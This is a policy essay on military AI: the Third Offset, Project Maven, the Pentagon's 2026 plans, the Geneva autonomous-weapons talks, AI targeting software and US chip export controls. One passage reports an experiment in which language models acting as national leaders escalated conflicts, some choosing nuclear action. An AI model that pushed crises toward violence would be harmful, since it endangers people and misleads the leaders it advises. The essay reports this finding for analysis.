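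Robert Work expected AI to restore the US military's lead by speeding up battle networks, so that a force could understand the battlefield, decide and shoot sooner. Hasik (2018), in *Beyond the Third Offset*, objected that it was "not obvious" how AI and autonomy would offset anything. Nuclear weapons had made up for a particular Soviet advantage, whereas faster networks are useful to whoever has them. Both armies in Ukraine have used cheap drones in enormous numbers without either gaining a lasting lead. Work could reply that he never expected technology to be enough on its own. He also wanted new ways of fighting and organizing, and an army that adopts these sooner can get more from the same machines.

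The strategy's weakest premise was that the lead would last. CNA's *AI and Autonomy Opportunities and Challenges* points out that the Pentagon had paid for most of the technology behind the first two offsets, while the third depended on commercial work. Matt Turpin, a Pentagon official who worked on the strategy, illustrated the change with Teddy Ruxpin, a talking toy bear of the 1980s that the United States had once blocked from export to the Soviet Union because of its electronics. By the mid-2010s, Turpin said, China would have been supplying the parts. *Learning systems autonomy and human* (2015) reports that officials believed the country needed a third offset because adversaries were arming themselves with commercial technologies available to anyone. If so, adversaries could be expected to do the same with AI.

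An advantage could still last if it lay in something harder to copy than software. Ding and Dafoe's comparison of AI with electricity suggests that the benefits go to countries that spread a technology widely and adapt their institutions to it. Computing power may also be harder to copy, and the United States later tried to prolong its advantage there through export controls on chips.

A military lead deters rivals only if they know about it. Work's team therefore planned to decide which capabilities to reveal for deterrence and which to hide for use in war. The choice is especially hard with AI. Rivals can count bombers, but they can't easily judge software they have never seen, and a demonstration might help them copy or defeat it. The lead won't deter rivals who underestimate it, and those who overestimate it may decide to fight before it grows. Historians can't be sure that the Soviet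 Union would have invaded without the earlier offsets, so the Cold War doesn't show whether offsets deter.

### Why the label faded

Work left office in July 2017. His successor, Patrick Shanahan, chaired only one meeting of the panel that coordinated the strategy, and the panel stopped meeting in mid-2018. James Mattis, the new defense secretary, told General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that the Third Offset was a method of getting new capabilities, not a strategy. Work came to think a duller name would have met less resistance.

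The ideas behind the Third Offset outlasted the name. For most of the Obama years, the White House resisted describing China as a potential adversary. The 2018 National Defense Strategy declared competition between states, rather than terrorism, the main concern of American national security, and it listed AI and autonomy among the technologies that mattered most. Gentile and colleagues conclude that the Third Offset ended largely because Work had succeeded. Their evidence comes mainly from interviews with participants, who had reason to remember the effort as a success. They concede that the change in priorities might have happened anyway, because Russia had seized Crimea and China was building military bases on reefs in the South China Sea. They also mention, without assessing it, the possibility that officials called Russia and China competitors to justify spending on new technology.

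People outside government still use the word "offset". In 2025 a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, published "Offset X Evolved", a plan to use sensors, AI and autonomy to make up for China's greater numbers (Waterman, 2025, *Pentagon Needs a Digital Command as Part of New Approach to Key Technologies*).

### Project Maven and the AI commission

Robert Work started Project Maven, the best-known program to come out of the Third Offset Strategy, in April 2017, three months before he left the Pentagon. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and Maven used machine learning to pick out people, vehicles and buildings. The military was using it in the Middle East by the end of the year. In 2018 several thousand Google employees protested against their company's part in the project, and Google let its contract lapse.

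Maven grew anyway, into a system that combines many kinds of intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. In 2024 the Pentagon gave the software company Palantir a Maven contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. By then the system had more than 20,000 users.

The one meeting Shanahan chaired included a briefing on Maven. Kathryn Harris, an official who worked on the offset, believes the conversations that followed led to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which Shanahan created in 2018 to spread AI through the armed forces. The Pentagon published its first AI strategy in February 2019, and in 2022 it merged the center into a new Chief Digital and AI Office.

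Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018, with Schmidt as chairman and Work as vice chairman. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. The commissioners wanted the armed forces "AI-ready" by 2025 and asked Congress to double federal spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion. Although their report was mainly about winning a competition, it also treated AI to some extent as a weapon and a catastrophic hazard. They opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, partly because they doubted that Russia and China would comply, but they wanted both countries and the United States to promise that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons. They also proposed talks on how AI might escalate a crisis.

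### The Pentagon's plans in 2026

In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called military AI a race "for the foreseeable future" and ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force. He set up seven projects with monthly progress reports. They include a contest to find new ways to fight with and against AI, software agents to help plan campaigns and direct attacks, and GenAI.mil, which gives the department's staff access to commercial AI models.

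Hegseth listed American advantages in computing, capital markets and private innovation, along with two decades of combat data that he said no other military could replicate. Much of that data, however, came from wars against insurgents and may be of limited use against the Chinese navy. Other parts of the memo suggest that Hegseth did not expect any particular technical lead to last. Suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release, a requirement that a department confident of staying years ahead would not need. Hegseth was asking for a permanently faster pace rather than the lasting advantage that Work had hoped for.

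Hegseth listed testing, certification and contracting rules among the possible "blockers" to remove, and created a board that could waive any requirement not set by law. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment", which in AI research usually means making a system do what people intend. If he meant it in that sense, he acknowledged a danger that would exist whoever held the technology, but ranked it below the danger of falling behind. He offered no evidence for this ranking. In the memo, he also told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, a demand the Pentagon and Anthropic would soon disagree over.

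GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the department built GenAI.mil for its three million personnel. The department counted more than a million users within about two months of the launch in December 2025. That count shows that people tried the tools, but not that the tools made the armed forces stronger.

Drones account for much larger sums. For fiscal year 2027, the department requested about $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group, which had previously received about $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog. In total, the department requested nearly $74 billion for drones and defenses against them.

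On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*. He named the project to build it after the Battle of Agincourt, where English longbowmen defeated a larger French army in 1415, although France eventually won the war, as Vincent (2026) notes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The project's leaders plan to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command operating by 1 October. Congress must authorize a new combatant command, but the leaders wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if it did not. The start-up money depends on a bill that may not pass, according to Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*.

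The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", or making an enemy spend more to stop a weapon than the weapon costs. This partly reverses the earlier offsets, in which the United States used better weapons to make up for smaller numbers. According to the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, adversaries now make millions of unmanned systems a year, and the United States has been slow to field its own. To catch up, the United States will have to compete in numbers, where China has an advantage because of its factories. Chastain (2026), in *Hegseth Announces New Autonomous Warfare Command to Transform Drone Warfare*, quotes a statement that credits "cheap compute, super intelligence, and advanced commercial manufacturing" with spreading precise, low-cost weapons ("Super Intelligence" has been the US government's term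 for AI in general since September 2026). In 2014 officials had hoped that AI would give the United States an advantage over rivals that also had precision weapons, but by 2026 it was helping more countries to get those weapons.

### How China read the strategy

Chinese military writers studied the Third Offset closely and understood that it was aimed at their country. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) describes how they combined American ideas with their own theory of "intelligentized" warfare. In this theory, armies first mechanized, then linked their forces through information networks, and will next use AI throughout, from command to logistics to weapons. Some expected that combat would eventually become too fast for human minds to follow. Many saw an opportunity as well as a threat, because a new kind of war might let China overtake the United States, whose advantages lay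 in older ways of fighting.

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make China the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030, and in October President Xi Jinping called for faster development of military "intelligentization". In its 2019 defense white paper, China accused the United States of seeking absolute military superiority and said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment and estimated that China's armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the American military.

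The sequence of events partly supports the charge that American officials helped create the race they described, since each side could cite the other's documents as evidence that it was already in one. In 2014, American officials announced that they would use new technology to regain superiority over China. Chinese officers studied the plan and called for a response, and the American AI commission then cited China's ambitions as a reason to spend more.

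The military rivalry would very probably have existed without the Third Offset, and AI would have become part of it eventually. China had been building missiles to keep American forces away from its coast for about two decades before Hagel's speech, and in 2015 Work was already saying that China and Russia had programs for robotic combat. Chinese officers were also deeply impressed in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, in a match that would have taken place without any Pentagon strategy. The strategy most likely brought AI into the rivalry sooner, by showing Chinese planners which technology the Pentagon thought would decide the next war.

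## The autonomous weapons talks and AI as a weapon to regulate

In May 2014, diplomats met in Geneva to discuss whether international law should forbid autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Six months later, Chuck Hagel announced the search for a new offset, which would include some of these weapons. The Geneva talks are still going and are the longest-running international talks on military AI.

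### From expert meetings to a draft text

Campaigners put autonomous weapons on the agenda. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in November 2012, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations, began work the following April. In November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold a meeting of experts. The CCW, which dates from 1980, is a framework to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

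After three years of informal meetings, a formal Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017 and by 2019 had agreed on eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for using them, and states should check that new weapons are lawful. States should also guard the technology against hackers and terrorists, avoid rules that hamper peaceful uses, and not describe machines as if they were human. None of the principles specifies what a person must do in an attack, which is probably why both supporters and opponents of a treaty could accept them.

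Treaty supporters failed to win a negotiating mandate in 2021 because a few states, including Russia, opposed it. They then turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2023 the Assembly voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to ask the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A year later it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations in New York. The United States supported both resolutions. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 156 to 5 for a third resolution, with the United States and Russia among those opposed. The resolutions were not binding, but they showed that few governments opposed the talks outright.

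Meanwhile the CCW parties had told their experts to write the "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, kept a draft known as the rolling text, which he revised as the sessions went on.

### Definitions, human control and the two-tier approach

The experts never agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) sees the lack of an agreed definition as a critical gap now that the Pentagon is putting AI into weapons. A broad definition would include the Phalanx, a gun that has defended warships since about 1980 and can shoot down missiles without waiting for an order. A single word can change what a definition covers. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair restored "identify"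 alongside "select and engage" in the list of things the weapon does by itself. This raised concerns that the definition would cover fewer weapons, presumably because a weapon might then escape the rules if a person did any one of the three.

Campaigners wanted the rules to require "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organization Article 36 introduced in 2013. It has no official definition, but the idea is that the people in charge must understand what the weapon will do where they use it, be able to limit where and for how long it operates, and answer for the result. Such control can come before launch. A commander who sends a missile to look for radars over open sea for ten minutes may have more control than an operator who watches a screen while a drone hunts in a city. American officials prefer "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", because they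 think "control" suggests a person steering the weapon throughout. The rolling text combined the two as "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

Legal review of new weapons predates the talks. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined the protocol but reviews its weapons anyway. Few states publish their reviews, and a review covers the weapon only as it was when reviewed. If the maker later retrains the software, the weapon may behave differently, and lawyers would have to decide whether it counts as new.

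Most treaty supporters favor a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) proposed banning systems that target people and allowing the others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Human Rights Watch welcomes the draft's two-tier structure in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). But much of what the draft prohibited was already illegal. Under the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026), states could not direct lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) at civilians, which the law forbids with any weapon. The requirement of human judgement and control was the more important addition, and delegates argued about it until the end.

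### What the governments want

The United States has long argued that the existing laws of war are sufficient because they govern what armed forces do with any weapon. American officials added in a 2018 paper for the talks that autonomy can make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians. In 2023, the United States and six allies proposed draft articles that would have spelled out what existing law already requires. The United States now largely favors leaving controls to individual states, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *The Guardian*.

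Russia also considers existing law sufficient, and has warned that a definition could hold back civilian robotics. It insists that the CCW, where it has a veto, is the only proper forum. Turkey has a similar view. According to a UN transcript, its delegate told the experts that references to human control created no new legal standard and did not require "constant direct human control".

China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 its diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. They defined such weapons by five features, including that nobody could stop them after launch. Few commanders would want a weapon like that, so the ban would have restricted China very little. Chinese diplomats have since distinguished "unacceptable" systems from "acceptable" ones, which resembles the two-tier approach, and say they could support a binding agreement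 when conditions are ripe. China abstained on the 2023 resolution.

Supporters of a treaty include most of Latin America and several NATO members, such as France, Germany and Italy. They argue that the existing laws of war place duties on people and states, not on machines, which leaves what ThePrint describes as supposed gaps in accountability. If a weapon unexpectedly attacks a school bus, a court might find no one guilty, because the commander may not have meant to hit it and the programmer may never have heard of the war. Many also think it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person, however accurate the machine is. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the draft by August 2026, and in November the campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

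Both camps treat AI as a weapon, but the opponents of a treaty also have motives that fit the view of AI as a strategic asset. The United States is building an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Russia is fighting a war in which both sides keep adding autonomy to their drones. Their interest in avoiding limits doesn't make their legal argument wrong, and a treaty that only careful armies obeyed could put those armies at a disadvantage.

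### The decisions of September and November 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. On the last day, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it behind closed doors, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a summary of reporting by *The Washington Post*. They removed the requirement that the weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, and a provision that people must review targets identified by AI before an attack. The State Department and the Russian foreign ministry did not answer the newspaper's questions. The final report still described human judgement and control as necessary for complying with the law. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the report a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

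The CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, was to decide whether to start those negotiations. A group of 50 states led by Ireland wanted 25 days of treaty negotiations in 2027. Seven states, including Ireland, Brazil and Austria, wanted the parties to negotiate a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At around two in the morning, the draft called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

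On 21 November the parties agreed to develop an instrument by 2028, again by consensus, and left its legal status open. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding agreement.

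The change of verb may matter less than campaigners feared. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the convention five years later. But that committee's mandate specified a convention from the start, while the Geneva mandate leaves Russia and the United States free to insist on a non-binding document. Treaty supporters could negotiate outside the CCW, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties changed what many armies bought and used, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither.

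### Directive 3000.09, the Political Declaration and REAIM

While diplomats argued over a treaty, the Pentagon issued its own rules, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and revised them in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, and testers must show that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are generally exempt from the senior review. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive, but the Pentagon had not released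 the new version by late September.

A directive can be demanding because the government that writes it also enforces it, but the same government can rewrite it or waive the reviews. It also gives other countries little assurance. In February 2023, the United States tried to extend some of the same practices abroad by launching its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, which isn't legally binding and covers military AI in general, not just weapons. They undertake to conduct legal reviews, test their systems, train people not to trust those systems too much, and keep the ability to switch them off. An early version called for human control over nuclear decisions. The final version left that out, though Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in November 2024.

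The declaration first appeared at a summit in The Hague on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started. REAIM also covers military AI as a whole, including intelligence and decision support, but this wider scope has not made it easier for the main powers to agree. China and the United States both endorsed the call to action from The Hague. In Seoul in 2024, 61 states endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

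### What the talks taught diplomats to look at

More than a decade of talks led diplomats to see military AI as an object with a weapon attached. In this view, the moment that matters is the attack, and a good outcome is an attack that complies with the laws of war. This view has influenced later documents, even where they cover more than weapons, since human judgment, responsible command and legal review all reappear in the Political Declaration and the REAIM texts.

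Some of this narrowness dates from the start of the talks. The CCW deals with conventional weapons, and governments send disarmament diplomats and military lawyers to its meetings. These officials had good reason to prefer a bounded subject, because nobody can write a precise rule covering every military use of computers. The subject narrowed further in September 2026, when the final report lost its references to the weapons' design and development, and its legal framework shrank from international law in general to the laws of war.

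Other military uses of AI got less attention. Software may select the names an intelligence analyst sends to a commander, but it does not attack anyone. Cyber operations have their own UN talks, and Directive 3000.09 expressly excludes autonomous cyber capabilities. A general-purpose model is not a weapon when a company trains it and may never become one, but a general staff can still ask it for advice on a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers had five language models act as the leaders of imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. Those models are now old, and a simulation differs from a real crisis. But the Geneva talks would not cover a model that gave such advice to a real leader, because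 a human would give the order.

### Software that proposes targets

Suppose an air force has software that uses drone video, phone records and intercepted calls to estimate how likely each building in a city is to be an enemy command post. When the estimate is high enough, the building appears on an officer's screen with a photograph and a button. The officer has about twenty seconds to decide whether to click the button, which sends the coordinates to an aircraft whose crew drops a bomb.

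Armed forces already use software much like this. The American military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, according to IANS, again citing *The Washington Post*. That averages one target every 86 seconds, though the average does not show how long anyone spent checking each one. In 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that officers using a system called Lavender had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike on that person in Gaza. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

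Under Directive 3000.09, a bomb that goes where an officer sends it is at most semi-autonomous, and software that is not part of a weapon system falls outside the directive. The definition in the rolling text also excludes this arrangement, since a person intervenes between identification and attack. China's definition excludes it because the officer can always decline to click. These definitions all concern what the machine does without a person, but the problem here is that the person may add almost nothing. In 2003 the crew of an American Patriot missile battery accepted their system's mistaken identification of a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both airmen.

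| | What it covers | Legal force | Does it cover the targeting software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW draft elements | Lethal autonomous weapons | None yet | No, because a person approves each target |
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Binds the US military | No, unless the software is part of a weapon system |
| Political Declaration | Military AI in general | None | Yes, in general terms |
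| REAIM documents | Military AI in general | None | Yes, in general terms |

The provision on reviewing AI-identified targets, which the experts dropped in September, came closest to addressing the problem. But it might not have helped, because it belonged to a text about autonomous weapons, and an officer could have called the twenty seconds a review. Meaningful human control would be a better test because it depends on what the officer knew and had time to consider.

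The officer is still bound by the laws of war, which require those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, whatever software they use. Feasibility depends partly on staffing. One officer who spends twenty seconds on each of 1,000 targets finishes in under six hours. Spending half an hour on each would take 500 hours, or about 21 officers working around the clock for a day. A large air force could find that many officers, so a rule that set a minimum standard of checking would be demanding but practical, and it wouldn't require anyone to define an autonomous weapon.

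### Can rules on use work without control of the technology?

Critics of the weapon frame argue that AI is poorly suited to arms control because there is no clear object to count or inspect. Fujimoto and Benz contrast it with the missiles covered by the treaty that eliminated medium-range nuclear missiles in Europe. Two Soviet missiles looked the same from the outside, but only one was illegal, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Inspectors have no comparable instrument for AI. A software update can turn a drone that needs permission to fire into one that doesn't, without changing how it looks. Private companies also do most of the work on AI, and the technology changes faster than diplomats negotiate. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for limits, and that governments could begin with confidence-building measures, such as telling each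 other more about their military research.

Defenders of the Geneva talks can reply that states can restrict how a technology is used without controlling the technology itself. In 1925 states banned the use of poison gas in war without banning chlorine, which industry needed. In 1995 the CCW's members banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, and armies kept the lasers they used to measure distance and guide bombs. Such rules forbid an act, so they can apply even if the technology is dual-use or made by a private company. States may also obey without inspections, because they fear retaliation in kind or their officers don't want weapons they can't direct.

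The reply is good where outsiders can see a violation. Investigators could often establish that an autonomous weapon had hunted individual people, or had operated for days in a crowded city. The reply is weaker where the rule concerns human judgment. Gas leaves traces in its victims, but a crater looks the same whether an officer studied the target for an hour or approved it after twenty seconds. Telling the difference would require records of what the software recommended and what the officer did. In September, the experts' report also lost its references to traceability and explainability, which might have led states to keep such records.

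Rules on use also work only on people who intend to obey them or can expect punishment for breaking them. They can restrain an air force with lawyers and a chain of command, but they do little to stop a criminal group with a stolen model. A government worried about who holds the technology needs ways to deny access to it, and those depend on finding something the government can physically control.

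## Export controls on chips and model weights

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, which officials can count and stop at a border. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Since October 2022 the United States has used its position in this supply chain to limit what China can buy. Officials have justified the limits by describing advanced AI as a strategic asset, a weapon and a catastrophic hazard.

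### How the 2022 controls work

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it normally refused them. It also restricted exports of the machines that make such chips. BIS (2022) cited weapons of mass destruction, military modernization and human rights abuses as its reasons, which belong to the weapon frame.

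A performance threshold determines which chips need a licence. Since October 2023 the main measure has been total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly:

*TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed*

Data-center chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more need a licence. Nvidia's H200 performs nearly 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and multiplying the two figures gives a TPP of about 15,800. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 can also need a licence if it packs that performance into a small area. Without this second rule, a buyer could wire together many small chips that each fell below the 4,800 limit.

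The 2022 threshold applied only to chips that also had fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. BIS dropped the connection test in 2023, which brought those chips under the export controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can restrict the shipment of an Nvidia chip from Taiwan to Shanghai even if the chip never enters the United States. It does this through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to some foreign-made goods if their makers use American technology, software or tools, as nearly every advanced chip factory does. The United States had earlier used the rule against the Chinese company Huawei.

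Three weeks before the controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had made a different case for restricting chips, based on the asset frame. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said that the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. He also said that export controls themselves could be a "strategic asset", because they had forced Russia to put dishwasher chips in military equipment.

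The controls cover a Chinese shopping site as well as a missile laboratory, which fits Sullivan's reasoning better than it fits the official notice. But officials also argued that they could not stop a civilian company from giving the army its chips or computing time on them. If they were right, a broad ban also makes sense when AI is viewed as a weapon.

### The 2025 rule on chips and model weights

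On 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office, BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the buyer. Companies from 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. BIS would still normally refuse licences for China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo.

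Every other country, including India, Poland and Switzerland, could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million, or about 50,000 H200s, by the end of 2027. Data-center operators who accepted strict security requirements could install more, but BIS set their limits about a year behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

The rule also created the first American export licence requirement for model weights. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations, roughly what 8,000 H200s can do in a year. Developers could still let foreigners use such a model over the internet, but they needed a licence to store the weights abroad unless an exception for trusted companies and countries applied.

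This rule came closer than any other American export rule to treating a trained model as a munition. Weights would legally have been dual-use goods, on the Commerce Department's control list rather than the State Department's munitions list, but officials would have decided who could hold a copy, where, and under what security. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had tried to identify hacking tools by what they did, whereas BIS identified models by the amount of computation used to train them. Computation is easier to measure, but Gupta and Reddie criticize its use as a proxy for danger.

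BIS exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, as it usually does with published technology. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, since requiring a licence would protect little that an adversary couldn't get for free.

BIS's reasons drew on all three frames. It argued that American security required leadership in AI and that AI might help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. It also quoted a presidential memorandum warning that harm "could occur even without malicious intent", and wanted time to develop safeguards for each generation of models before the weights spread.

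### Why the rule fell and what replaced it

Allies and American companies objected that the rule would weaken American competitiveness and innovation, according to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, a law firm's summary. Countries outside the favored 18 also resented being put in the second tier. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

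It took eighteen months to do so. Meanwhile the government negotiated large chip sales directly with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere might violate American law. The older controls on China stayed in force. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that Chinese-owned companies needed licences wherever they were (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026).

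The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also addressed a gap in the controls on shipments, which had let Chinese companies rent American chips in foreign data centers without importing any. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data center will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s. Exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on. Online shops' recommendation systems are exempt from the first requirement, and companies with American headquarters are exempt from the second if their suppliers report the sales, as Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China's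 remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

A scandal probably affected the rule's timing. Jensen Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company. US officials suspect Megaspeed of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. BIS (2026) still used the language of the asset frame in its announcement, promising to promote "the global adoption of American technology" while it restricted access.

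### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 thresholds. Its total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368 fell just below a limit of 2,400 that applied to weaker chips, but its fast memory made it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for it anyway, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the administration reversed itself, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws and discouraged companies from buying the chip, so few sales followed.

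In December 2025, a few weeks after meeting President Xi, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance. BIS set the terms in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced near-automatic refusal of license applications with case-by-case review. An exporter must show that its sales will not delay American orders and that China will get at most half as many of the chips as American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must have no prohibited military use for the chips and must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

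These conditions combine two frames. The checks on military use belong to the weapon frame, while the volume limit and the priority for American customers belong to the strategic-asset frame because they protect the American lead. The government also charges a 25 percent tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, but the tariff does not make them less useful to an army. BIS justified the sales by the need to maintain American "technological superiority", much the same reason Sullivan had given for refusing them.

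Few chips reached China at first. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips (Reuters, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026), though their American allowances were reportedly as high as 100,000 each (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

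China had become stricter than the United States about Chinese purchases of Nvidia's AI chips. Washington approved ten buyers, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200 chips were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, which American export law treats as part of China. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter and was no longer shipping any. She did not explain why or say the halt was permanent. At $25,000 or more per chip, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 chips, so the 600,000 figure must include other sales or be too high.

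### Deny the chips or sell them?

Supporters of denying China advanced chips argue that computing power is the part of AI that is hardest for China to copy. Research papers and engineers cross borders easily, but advanced chip factories depend on machines that only a few companies can build. In their view, every H200 sold to a Chinese laboratory helps it train or run models that compete with American ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave this argument some support in 2024 when he said that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money.

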